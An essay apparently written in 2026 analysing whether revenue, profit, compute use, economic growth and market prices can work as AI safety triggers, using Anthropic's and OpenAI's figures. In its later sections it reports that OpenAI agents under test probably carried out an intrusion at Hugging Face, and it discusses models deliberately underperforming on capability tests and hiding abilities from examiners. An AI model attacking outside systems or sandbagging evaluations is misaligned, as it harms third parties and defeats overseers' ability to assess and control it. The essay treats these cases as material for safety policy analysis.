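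A shortage of chips can also limit sales. Anthropic writes in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its revenue in 2026 depended partly on how many chips it ordered in 2025.

Anthropic also decides how to divide its chips between customers and its own work. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending went to serving paying customers, while at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had moved ten percentage points of that spending from research to customers, it could have served roughly a third more of them, which would have raised its revenue but might have delayed its next model.

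A developer's internal use of its model brings in no revenue by itself, however capable the model is. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and no customer paid for that work. If a developer used its best model only in its own laboratory, or withheld a dangerous one from sale, its revenue would not reflect what that model can do.

### Why revenue can overstate demand

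A developer can also raise its revenue by selling below cost. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses computing that costs the developer $600. The developer records $200 of revenue, but the subscriber might leave if the price covered the cost. Such subsidies don't explain Anthropic's recent growth. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85% a year later. Customers as a whole now pay more than they cost to serve, though some heavy users may still pay less.

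Money from suppliers is harder to interpret. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon by 2036. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, also bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its stock market listing in November 2026.

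Critics call these deals circular because the companies that invest in Anthropic are also paid by it. But when Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, the payment counts as revenue for Amazon and a cost for Anthropic. The investment helps Anthropic's own revenue only indirectly, by paying for chips that let it serve more customers or charge them less. An investor would add to that revenue more directly if it bought Claude in return for favourable terms on its investment. Anthropic describes the cloud companies as customers as well as investors, so some of its revenue comes from its shareholders, but that alone doesn't show that they bought anything they didn't need.

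### Run rate and booked revenue

A run rate is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year if its latest month repeated itself. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* gives Anthropic's formula:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the past 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

If a customer spent $1 billion on a single job during those 28 days, that would add $13 billion to the run rate but only $1 billion to booked revenue. The two measures also differ when a company is growing fast, because the year's booked revenue includes the months when it was smaller.

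Anthropic's run rate has far exceeded its booked revenue. The company reported revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee for the 12 months to September 2026, when it had about 5,300 employees, which implies booked revenue of about $35 billion. Its run rate had already passed $65 billion. A trigger set at $50 billion of annual revenue would have been met by the summer if it used run rate, but not by the end of September if it used booked revenue.

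The run rate is useful for a safety trigger because it is available early. In this case it was also about right, because the $16.96 billion that Anthropic booked from July to September is equivalent to $68 billion a year. But accounting rules don't define how to calculate a run rate, so a company can choose a formula that suits it. National Law Review also warns that Anthropic planned to publish a run rate for the end of October beside accounts that stopped at the end of September, which would make the two hard to compare.

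### Gross and net revenue

The main dispute over Anthropic's figures in 2026 was about how to count sales made through cloud companies. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy access to Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $10, a developer using the gross method records $100 of revenue and a $10 expense, while one using the net method records $90 of revenue and the same profit.

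Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI uses the net method for some of its sales through partners such as Microsoft, so comparing their revenue exaggerates Anthropic's lead. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the net method would reduce the company's revenue by 6% to 10%, which would have left Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI's $40 billion.

Anthropic's filing suggests a larger effect. The Hindustan Times reports that cloud partners accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and that its fees to them were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase alone is about 17% of the $16.3 billion it booked. Some of the fees might count as an expense under either method, so the true reduction could be smaller. But if a $65 billion run rate fell by the full 17%, Anthropic's lead would shrink to about $14 billion.

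US accounting rules require each company to choose its method according to who controls the service before the customer receives it. If the cloud company only arranges the sale, it is an agent, and the developer records the full price. If the cloud company controls the service and sells it on, it is the principal, and the developer records only what the cloud company pays. The test takes judgement because contracts divide control in complicated ways. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions.

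In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected the SEC to look closely at this choice. Anthropic still used the gross method in the filing it made public in October. That doesn't mean regulators approved the method, since the filing's cover warns that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

### How many answers there are to "did it make a profit?"

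Profit leaves more room for judgement than revenue does. For the first half of 2026, the figures that Financial Express and OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* took from the filing include five measures of whether Anthropic made money:

| Measure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6 billion |
| Adjusted net income | +$2.7 billion |
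| Free cash flow | +$3.4 billion |

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. Adjusted figures leave out costs that management considers unrepresentative. At technology companies, these often include shares given to employees. Free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus what it spends on equipment.

The net loss is so much larger because Anthropic had borrowed money from investors through notes that they could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. That increase made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss, though Anthropic had not spent the money. A trigger based on net profit would therefore have been further from being met because investors had become more optimistic about the company.

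Even the value of the notes depends on judgement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

Operating profit avoids this problem but still depends on how the company accounts for chips. A company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to costs if the company expects to use it for six years, and $10,000 a year if it expects to use it for three. Accounting rules require a reasonable estimate, but management chooses the number of years. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

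Nobody knows how many years AI chips will stay worth using. They can run for many years, but newer chips may do the same work so much more cheaply that the old ones stop being worth the electricity. A company that assumes a long useful life reports higher profit now but risks a large loss later, if it has to admit that the chips are worth less than its accounts show.

A developer that rents chips doesn't have to make this estimate, but the type of contract can still change its profit. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to short-term computing rentals, which are recorded as costs immediately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also points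 to a jump in costs. A trigger based on profitability would have been met in the second quarter but not in the third, while revenue rose by 47%.

Companies have less choice in how they account for research costs. US rules generally require them to deduct these costs from profit immediately, even if the resulting product sells for years. This makes a growing developer look less profitable than it would if it spread the costs over several years, as it does for chips. The distortion may be small for AI because models go out of date quickly. OnlyCFO reports that models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

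Management has more say over which costs count as research. Anthropic counts the cost of developing models as research rather than as a cost of serving customers, which is normal for software companies. OnlyCFO calculates that if half of Anthropic's research spending counted as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after those costs) would be about 55%, compared with 85% under its current method. Operating profit would be the same either way, so this choice can affect a trigger based on gross margin but not one based on operating profit.

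| Figure | What US accounting rules fix | What management decides |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | No standard formula | The formula and the period |
| Sales through partners | The test of who controls the service | How the test applies to each contract |
| Chips | Their cost must be spread over their useful life | How many years that is |
| Research | The company must charge it at once | Where research ends and serving customers begins |

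### A worked example

Suppose customers pay $100 billion in a year for a developer's AI services, and resellers keep $10 billion of that. Running the service costs $50 billion, mostly for electricity, buildings and staff. The developer has bought chips for $120 billion and spends $20 billion on research.

Its revenue is $100 billion by the gross method or $90 billion by the net method. If the chips last six years, they cost $20 billion a year, and its profit in billions of dollars is

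100 − 10 − 50 − 20 − 20 = 0

If the chips last three years, they cost $40 billion a year, and the developer loses $20 billion. The developer's models, customers and cash flows are the same in both cases.

Now suppose the developer cuts its prices by 30% and customers use exactly as much as before. They pay $70 billion, and resellers who charge 10% keep $7 billion. The other costs don't change.

| | Gross revenue | Net revenue | Profit, chips over six years | Profit, chips over three years |
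|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $100 billion | $90 billion | $0 | −$20 billion |
| Prices 30% lower | $70 billion | $63 billion | −$27 billion | −$47 billion |

A reader who saw only these accounts could think that demand for AI had collapsed, though people are using just as much of it.

In practice, lower prices would attract more use. If running costs rise in line with use and the existing chips can handle the extra work, the developer would need about 3.1 times as much use to bring its profit back to zero over six years. Its gross revenue would then be about $215 billion. Profit is therefore a worse trigger than revenue, because use could roughly triple and revenue more than double while profit ended up where it started.

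Whether a developer writes off its chips over three or six years matters less for a test of total profit over a long period, such as the one reportedly in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract. If the chips last six years, the developer that writes them off in three reports $20 billion less profit in each of the first three years and $20 billion more in each of the next three. Its total profit is the same after six years but lower until then, so a safety trigger based on total profit could fire years late.

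### Goodhart's law and deliberate avoidance

All of this could happen at a company without a safety trigger, but a trigger would add a new reason to influence the figures. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to manage the economy through the money supply, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

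Revenue currently gives some indication of how much people use AI because developers want both use and revenue. If revenue above a threshold obliged a developer to pause, the developer would still want people to use its models but would have a reason to keep its revenue down. With a threshold of $95 billion, the developer in the example could avoid a pause by changing its contracts so that resellers controlled the service. It would then report revenue by the net method instead of the gross one, without losing any customers. It could also sell services through a separate company, or keep its best model for itself and sell products that the model helped to design.

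There is no public evidence that an AI developer has changed its pricing, accounting or releases to stay below a safety threshold. Competition with OpenAI and Google for customers can explain Anthropic's price cuts in September 2026. In the months before its listing, Anthropic also had a strong reason to show investors as much revenue as it could.

Evidence from other kinds of regulation suggests that firms are likely to avoid crossing a threshold when doing so is expensive. In France, many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. Some AI laws already use revenue thresholds, so developers may face a similar choice about whether to stay below them.

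A regulator would find it hard to prove avoidance, because a price cut looks the same whether a company makes it to win customers or to escape a safeguard. A rule that punished only deliberate avoidance would lead to long arguments about motives. It seems better to ignore motives and choose a measure that a price cut or a new contract can't change much.

### Better measures

Audited accounts would stop companies from inventing a run rate and make false figures riskier to publish. But until now they would have come very late, since Anthropic's 2023 accounts became public only in October 2026. The delay should shrink for Anthropic, which according to The Korea Times is the first frontier AI developer to list its shares. US-listed companies must publish results every quarter, and Anthropic took about a month to publish its third-quarter figures.

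An audit doesn't settle the choices that depend on judgement, because an auditor checks only whether each is reasonable. A regulator could settle some of them by writing its own definitions. For example, it could count everything that final customers pay and spread the cost of all AI chips over four years. These definitions would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would apply equally to every developer and prevent developers from switching from gross to net revenue. They would not help with large companies such as Google and Meta, where a better model might increase advertising sales without producing any revenue labelled as AI.

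A regulator could also correct for falling prices by valuing each year's use at the prices of a base year. In the example, this value would stay at $100 billion after the 30% cut. The method works like fixed weights in a test of valuable work and has a similar weakness. Models change so fast that the old service may soon no longer be sold, and the regulator would have to guess what the new one would have cost in the base year.

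The industry's total revenue may stay the same when customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, even though each company's revenue changes. The total is also harder to manipulate, because only a very large developer could keep it below a threshold by changing its own accounts. But the total can miss a dangerous system at one small company, and a price war would lower revenue across the industry.

Adding up AI companies' revenue can also count the same money more than once. Suppose customers pay a developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $50 for computing, and the cloud company pays a chip maker $20. The three companies have total revenue of $170, though customers spent only $100. To avoid double counting, a regulator has to know which payments pass between AI companies, and often can't learn this from public filings. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 relationships between Anthropic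 and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their filings. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in its prospectus.

Physical measures don't depend on prices or accounting. A regulator could measure how much computing a developer uses, in chip-hours or calculations performed. In the worked example, neither the price cut nor the choice of depreciation would change this figure. It would also include computing used for free services and internal research, which revenue leaves out.

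Orders for computing could even give advance warning, because developers place them long before the chips arrive. By November 2026 Anthropic had contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. But developers may not use all the computing they order. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period, and a developer can pay for capacity without using it.

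The main weakness of computing use is that models become more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone reduce the cost of a given level of performance about threefold each year. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow increasingly capable systems, and a regulator would have to keep lowering it. Chips also differ. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and doesn't publish how much of each it uses, so anyone converting its computing use into a common unit would need access to its records.

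Reporting total computing use would be more useful if developers also had to break it down by purpose. If a developer moved half of the chips that served customers to AI systems doing its own research, its revenue would fall and its total computing use would stay the same, so only the breakdown would reveal the change.

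## Whether an economic trigger can fire before the danger arrives

Even an economic measure that no company could distort would be useful for safety only if it gave people time to act, and that depends on how the danger arises. Some harms grow as more firms adopt AI, so adoption figures can provide warning of them. Other dangers exist as soon as a developer has a working system, before any customer has paid for it. The best-known AI safety cases of 2026 were of this second kind.

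### The timing condition

A trigger's lead time has to cover the publication of the figure as well as the response. With the ability arriving at *C*, the economic lag *L*, the response time *R* and the danger at *D* as before, and *P* for the time a company or statistical office takes to publish, safeguards are ready in time only if

*C* + *L* + *P* + *R* < *D*

The lag is negative if earlier, weaker systems push the measure over its threshold before the dangerous one exists.

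Reporting sales and then building safeguards can alone take most of a year. If a listed developer's sales reach the threshold in early February, it will report this in its quarterly accounts at the end of April. Safeguards that take six months to build will then be ready at the end of October, nine months after sales reached the threshold. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

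Delay is risky because capability keeps growing. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 during a six-month lag and 64 during a two-year lag.

These figures are only an illustration, because danger need not increase steadily with the length of task a system can do. An ability may become dangerous at one point and grow little more dangerous after that. In that case, a trigger that fired a month after that point would be almost as bad as one that fired two years after it.

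Lateness also matters more when people can't undo the harm. If banks adopt an AI system that makes unfair lending decisions, a regulator who notices a year late can still protect later applicants and compensate earlier ones. A late warning about an engineered pandemic would help much less.

### Lower thresholds

A lower threshold would fire earlier, but choosing one requires a forecast of revenue growth. Suppose a regulator believes that a dangerous ability will appear when a developer's annual revenue reaches $90 billion, and wants a year's notice. The threshold should be $10 billion if revenue grows ninefold a year, but $30 billion if it grows threefold. Both growth rates are realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold and OpenAI's more than threefold.

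The regulator could be wrong about how fast revenue will grow, or about how high it will be when the ability appears:

| Growth in revenue | Revenue when the ability appears | Notice from a $10 billion threshold | Notice from a $30 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninefold a year | $90 billion | 12 months | 6 months |
| Ninefold a year | $30 billion | 6 months | None |
| Threefold a year | $90 billion | 24 months | 12 months |
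| Threefold a year | $30 billion | 12 months | None |

If the ability appears at a third of the expected revenue, the regulator loses six months of notice if revenue grows ninefold annually, and twelve months if it grows threefold. In general, if revenue grows by a factor of *g* each year, setting the threshold too high by a factor of *f* shortens the notice by log *f* / log *g* years. The same error therefore takes away fewer months of notice when revenue grows faster, though each month may matter more if capability is also growing faster.

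A regulator can choose a sensible revenue threshold only if a given amount of revenue goes with roughly the same capabilities from one year or company to the next. Recent history suggests it doesn't. If OpenAI's growth was steady in 2025, its revenue run rate passed $10 billion in about June, about 15 months before it first rated a model Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Anthropic's run rate passed $10 billion early in 2026, about two months before METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted on release because of its cyber capability. The comparison is rough because the two companies judge danger by different standards, but a difference of a year is too large for a trigger that is supposed to give a year's notice.

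The relation between revenue and capability may be least stable when a regulator most needs it. When developers sell their best models soon after finishing them, revenue rises some time after capability does. Once they start withholding dangerous models, capability can rise without adding to revenue, and a revenue threshold based on earlier years will be too high.

A low threshold can also stop being useful as a warning once companies pass it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both passed $10 billion in revenue, so a trigger set there now only identifies them as large AI companies. A regulator could set a series of thresholds, such as $10 billion, $30 billion and $90 billion, but it would have to decide which safeguards each one required without knowing what the models could do by the time companies reached it.

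Acting too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favour large companies, barriers to open-source development and restrictions on defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the products and discoveries that a rule prevented. A threshold low enough to give warning in every row of the table could also require two years of precautions before there was anything to guard against.

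### Whether economic growth would come first

AI forecasters argued about a similar question before ChatGPT existed, using world output as the measure instead of revenue. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that humanity could easily reach a "point of no return" before AI noticeably speeds up economic growth. That point is the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

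Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different capabilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match. He accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up, so he claims only that growth is an unreliable guide to the danger.

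He gives several reasons why the danger might come first. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for a single brilliant AI adviser. Raising world output also requires factories, new products and time to win customers from established firms. Taking political or military control can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market.

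Kokotajlo's historical evidence is weaker. He points out that European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that growth was already accelerating by 1700. The commenter cited growth of 0.18% a year in the period up to 1700 and 0.41% a year between 1700 and 1820, but these figures appear to be for world population. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies. He also agreed in the same discussion that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would probably speed up there first.

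Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had predicted the opposite order in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. His main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful, and people will have strong reasons to deploy it. If he is right, a trigger set at 10% annual growth would fire before the most powerful systems arrived.

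In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, rejected the inference that a "slightly worse" AI system would be "almost as useful". He argued that regulation and institutional habits limit growth more than technology does. For instance, researchers can design a vaccine in about a day, but people wait much longer to receive it. Yudkowsky expected these barriers to hold until an AI system was powerful enough to get round them, by which time it would be too late to respond. If he is right, a growth trigger would not fire in time.

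Christiano is a leading advocate of the gradual view, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff. In that scenario, the most powerful systems arrive without years of rapid growth beforehand, so an economic trigger would give little warning.

Gradual progress in AI could also look sudden in economic statistics. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts very small, it can grow quickly for years without much effect on the total. A reply to the post makes this more precise by assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output. If human output stays constant, the economy grows as follows:

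| Year begins | Growth if AI output triples each year | Growth if AI output rises ninefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI output equals human output | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 years before | 7% | 1% |
| 2 years before | 20% | 9.8% |
| 1 year before | 50% | 80% |
| When they are equal | 100% | 400% |

If AI output triples each year, the economy roughly doubles over four years and then doubles again in one, as Christiano predicted. A trigger set at 10% growth fires on an annual growth figure of 20%, about a year before AI produces as much as all human workers. If AI output instead rises ninefold each year, growth of 9.8% falls just short of the trigger. The next year's growth is 80%, but by the time a statistical office publishes that figure, AI output has overtaken human output.

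This model leaves out weak links, which would make a growth trigger fire later than the model predicts, or not at all.

An economic trigger could measure what AI is able to do instead of waiting for growth. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI at a much higher level. Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in 2022, so falling prices don't change the result. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI that can readily do 20% of the tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that under many of the assumptions in his model, the shift from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace human researchers takes a few years or less. A trigger at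 20% might therefore give useful notice of AGI, but because it tests ability, someone would have to examine the systems.

### Dangers that arrive through adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for watching adoption. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt it slowly. They also expect risks to arise largely through deployment, because a system can do little harm without access to money, machinery or decisions. Organisations usually give a system that access gradually, after it has proved reliable at less important work.

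If they are right, *D* comes well after *C* for many risks, so an economic measure could cross its threshold in between. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects one insurance claim in 200. If insurers use it for 2% of a country's 10 million annual claims, it wrongly rejects 1,000 a year. If they use it for 60%, it wrongly rejects 30,000. A regulator that required independent checks once adoption reached 5% would act after some harm but before most of it. Adoption within the insurance industry would be a better measure than the developer's revenue, which combines insurance with programming and all other uses.

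The same reasoning applies to dependence on AI in essential services, where a fault does more damage as more hospitals or banks rely on the same system. It also applies to job losses, though even there waiting for the figures isn't always safe. Sarma and colleagues point out that extra unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that starts building them when unemployment rises may finish too late to help the people who needed them.

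Adoption is a poor guide when one user, or the developer itself, can cause the harm:

| Danger | What has to happen after the ability exists | Can adoption or revenue give early warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in insurance, lending or medicine | Many organisations adopt the system | Yes, if measured by sector |
| Widespread job losses | Employers reorganise work | Often, but help takes years to prepare |
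| A serious cyberattack | One capable group gains access | Not reliably |
| Help with making a pathogen | One person or group gains access and does the practical work | Not reliably |
| Loss of control during testing or internal research | The developer runs the system | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that misuse is harder in practice than in a test. Sarma and colleagues cite them for the point that a new ability may not help attackers much if other barriers remain. A would-be terrorist with a model's advice still needs a laboratory, and defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. So even harm from misuse may lag behind ability, but the length of the lag depends on how quickly attackers learn to use the system. Legitimate adoption is a poor guide to how ready criminals are, because they don't have to wait for a purchasing department or retrain a large workforce.

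Sarma and colleagues' recommendation to base safeguards on capability therefore seems right, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are correct about the practical barriers. A developer can use the delay to strengthen safeguards only if it knows about the ability, and it will find out sooner by testing the model than by waiting for sales.

### Three cases from 2026

The first case is Claude Mythos Preview. METR evaluated an early version in March 2026, and Anthropic limited who could use the model when it was released. Anthropic booked about $4.8 billion of revenue in the first three months of the year, nearly all of it from other models. That figure became public in late October, about seven months after METR's evaluation. A revenue run rate would have been available sooner, but it too would have reflected payments for older models.

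OpenAI's own assessment rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity risk before the model had any sales. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and began a limited release two days later. OpenAI's run rate of over $40 billion in August came from earlier models.

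The third case involved harm outside the developer's systems. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes an intrusion on July 11–13 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents were being tested and were not working for customers, so no revenue figure could have shown what they were doing. A breakdown of OpenAI's computing use might have shown that it was running a large test, but not that the test had gone wrong.

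Both developers were already earning billions of dollars, so an economic trigger with a low enough threshold would have fired before any of these events. But it would have been on for months, and no one could have used it to decide which model to restrict or which test to stop. It could have helped only if it had already led to general precautions, such as better isolation of systems under test.

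In these cases, developers restricted models because of their abilities while AI companies' revenue was still far too small to affect world growth noticeably. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of more than $105 billion, about 0.1% of world output. This supports Kokotajlo's view that danger can increase without a matching increase in growth. It doesn't refute Christiano, whose prediction concerned much more powerful systems, and none of these events was a point of no return.

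Capability tests did better in two of the three cases, since evaluations identified the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra before general sale. But the intrusion at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a trigger that waited for the test results would also have been late. A developer therefore needs some precautions before testing a system, based on a forecast of what it may be able to do. Public evidence is also biased towards capability tests, because the public wouldn't know if a test had missed a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

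### Economic measures as a backstop

Capability tests can fail because the examiners don't know how to get the best from a model, or because the model performs badly on purpose. Tests can also stop measuring the strongest systems reliably, as METR's time horizon has. Customers try a system on far more tasks than examiners do, so they may discover abilities that the tests missed. If customers suddenly start paying much more for a system that scored poorly, the tests may have underestimated it.

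The value of such a backstop depends on how many dangerous systems it catches after tests miss them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that tests identify 80 of 100 dangerous systems in time. Developers keep ten of the remaining 20 for internal use and sell the other ten, and sales of four grow quickly enough to set off an economic trigger before any serious harm. The backstop raises the number of systems caught from 80 to 84. Revenue can't make up for weak tests, because a trigger based on it misses every system that developers keep for internal use and many of those they sell.

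The two methods can also fail for the same reason, since a model that hides an ability from examiners may hide it from customers too. If the ability is useful only to criminals, honest customers won't pay extra for it. Revenue is more likely to reveal a general improvement, such as working much longer without help, which could make several kinds of misuse easier.

Even so, an economic trigger could be worth having as a backstop if it catches a few dangerous systems that other safeguards miss and costs little. The cost depends mostly on what the trigger requires. If it forced a developer to stop selling a model, each false alarm might cost billions of dollars, and a regulator would have to set the threshold high. If it required only a new round of independent tests, a false alarm would cost far less, and the regulator could set the threshold low enough to give earlier warning.

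Sarma and colleagues are cautious about automatic trip wires of any kind. They observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without dramatic changes in policy. They think it is hard to choose the right threshold or response in advance, so they prefer to use indicators to guide ongoing assessment.

Their caution is reasonable for a measure as unreliable as revenue, but if nobody has to act when an indicator changes, a developer under pressure from competitors can always find a reason to wait. Requiring the developer to test again avoids most of this difficulty, because a regulator can impose this duty without knowing what the tests will find. The results can then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

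Comparing revenue with test results may be more useful than setting a fixed revenue threshold. Suppose a developer's sales, adjusted for changes in price, rise fivefold in six months while its test scores hardly change. The cause could be better marketing, a new supply of chips, or an ability that the tests don't measure. A regulator could ask the developer to explain the increase, and order new tests if the explanation wasn't convincing. But low sales should never count as evidence that a model is safe.

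### Interest rates and company valuations

Market prices might avoid the delay, because they depend on what investors expect. If investors thought AI would transform the economy in ten years, some prices should change today. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this idea to real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) in *AGI and the EMH* (2023).

They argue that real rates should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save for the future, and so do people who doubt that they will live to see it. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest. In a simple version of the theory,

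*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* is the annual risk of extinction, *g* is the expected growth in consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth but a 5% annual risk of extinction, it rises to 8%.

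Long-term real rates could therefore rise years before AI changed output, and they would respond to the prospect of danger as well as prosperity. But the signal may be hard to see while most investors doubt that either is coming. If investors gave a 10% chance to 10% growth and otherwise expected 2%, the same theory implies that rates would rise by less than one percentage point. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than three points between late 2021 and late 2023, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Government borrowing can also push real rates up, so a regulator could easily mistake an ordinary rise in rates for news about AI.

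Interest rates also reflect what investors believe, which may be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in early 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They suggested this was a reason to doubt short timelines, but someone with good evidence for short timelines could equally conclude that the market was wrong. And because interest rates respond to very large changes in growth or survival, there is little reason to expect them to move in response to a single model with dangerous cyber abilities.

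Company valuations are more specific, but OpenAI's did not show when a dangerous ability would appear or in which model. The company was worth $852 billion at the end of March 2026, five months before it rated Astra Critical. In *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026), Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking new investment at $1.4 trillion. Investors clearly expected its systems to become more valuable. But a company's value can also fall while its models improve, if investors expect competitors to force down prices.

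Heavy investment in data centres has a similar weakness as a signal. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signs that the industry believes in rapid progress. But they note that the companies making the largest investments often make the boldest predictions too, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a competitor, even if it doubts that transformative AI is close.

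Investors also know little about unreleased models, and insider trading laws restrict trading by employees who know more. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability and keeps it secret, public share prices may not change until the developer announces it. A regulator with the right to see test results would find out before investors did.

Attaching a safety rule to a share price would also change the price. Suppose a listed developer had to pause training once its market value reached $3 trillion. Investors would expect the pause to reduce its profits, so they would pay less for the shares as the company approached that value, and it might never reach it. The price would then reflect the rule as well as investors' beliefs about the technology. A regulator can avoid some of this problem by using the price only to trigger an extra round of tests, which would have little effect on the value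 of the shares.

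## Economic and realised-effect triggers already in laws and safety frameworks

Most of the economic thresholds already in use decide who has to follow a rule or who receives help, and figures that arrive late do limited harm in those cases. AI developers' safety policies contain a riskier kind of threshold, which is reached when AI has measurably sped up the developer's research.

### Revenue tests in state laws

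California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses revenue to divide frontier AI developers into two groups. Its text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

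Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The plan must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. A developer's revenue therefore determines whether it must set these thresholds, and it sets them according to what its models can do.

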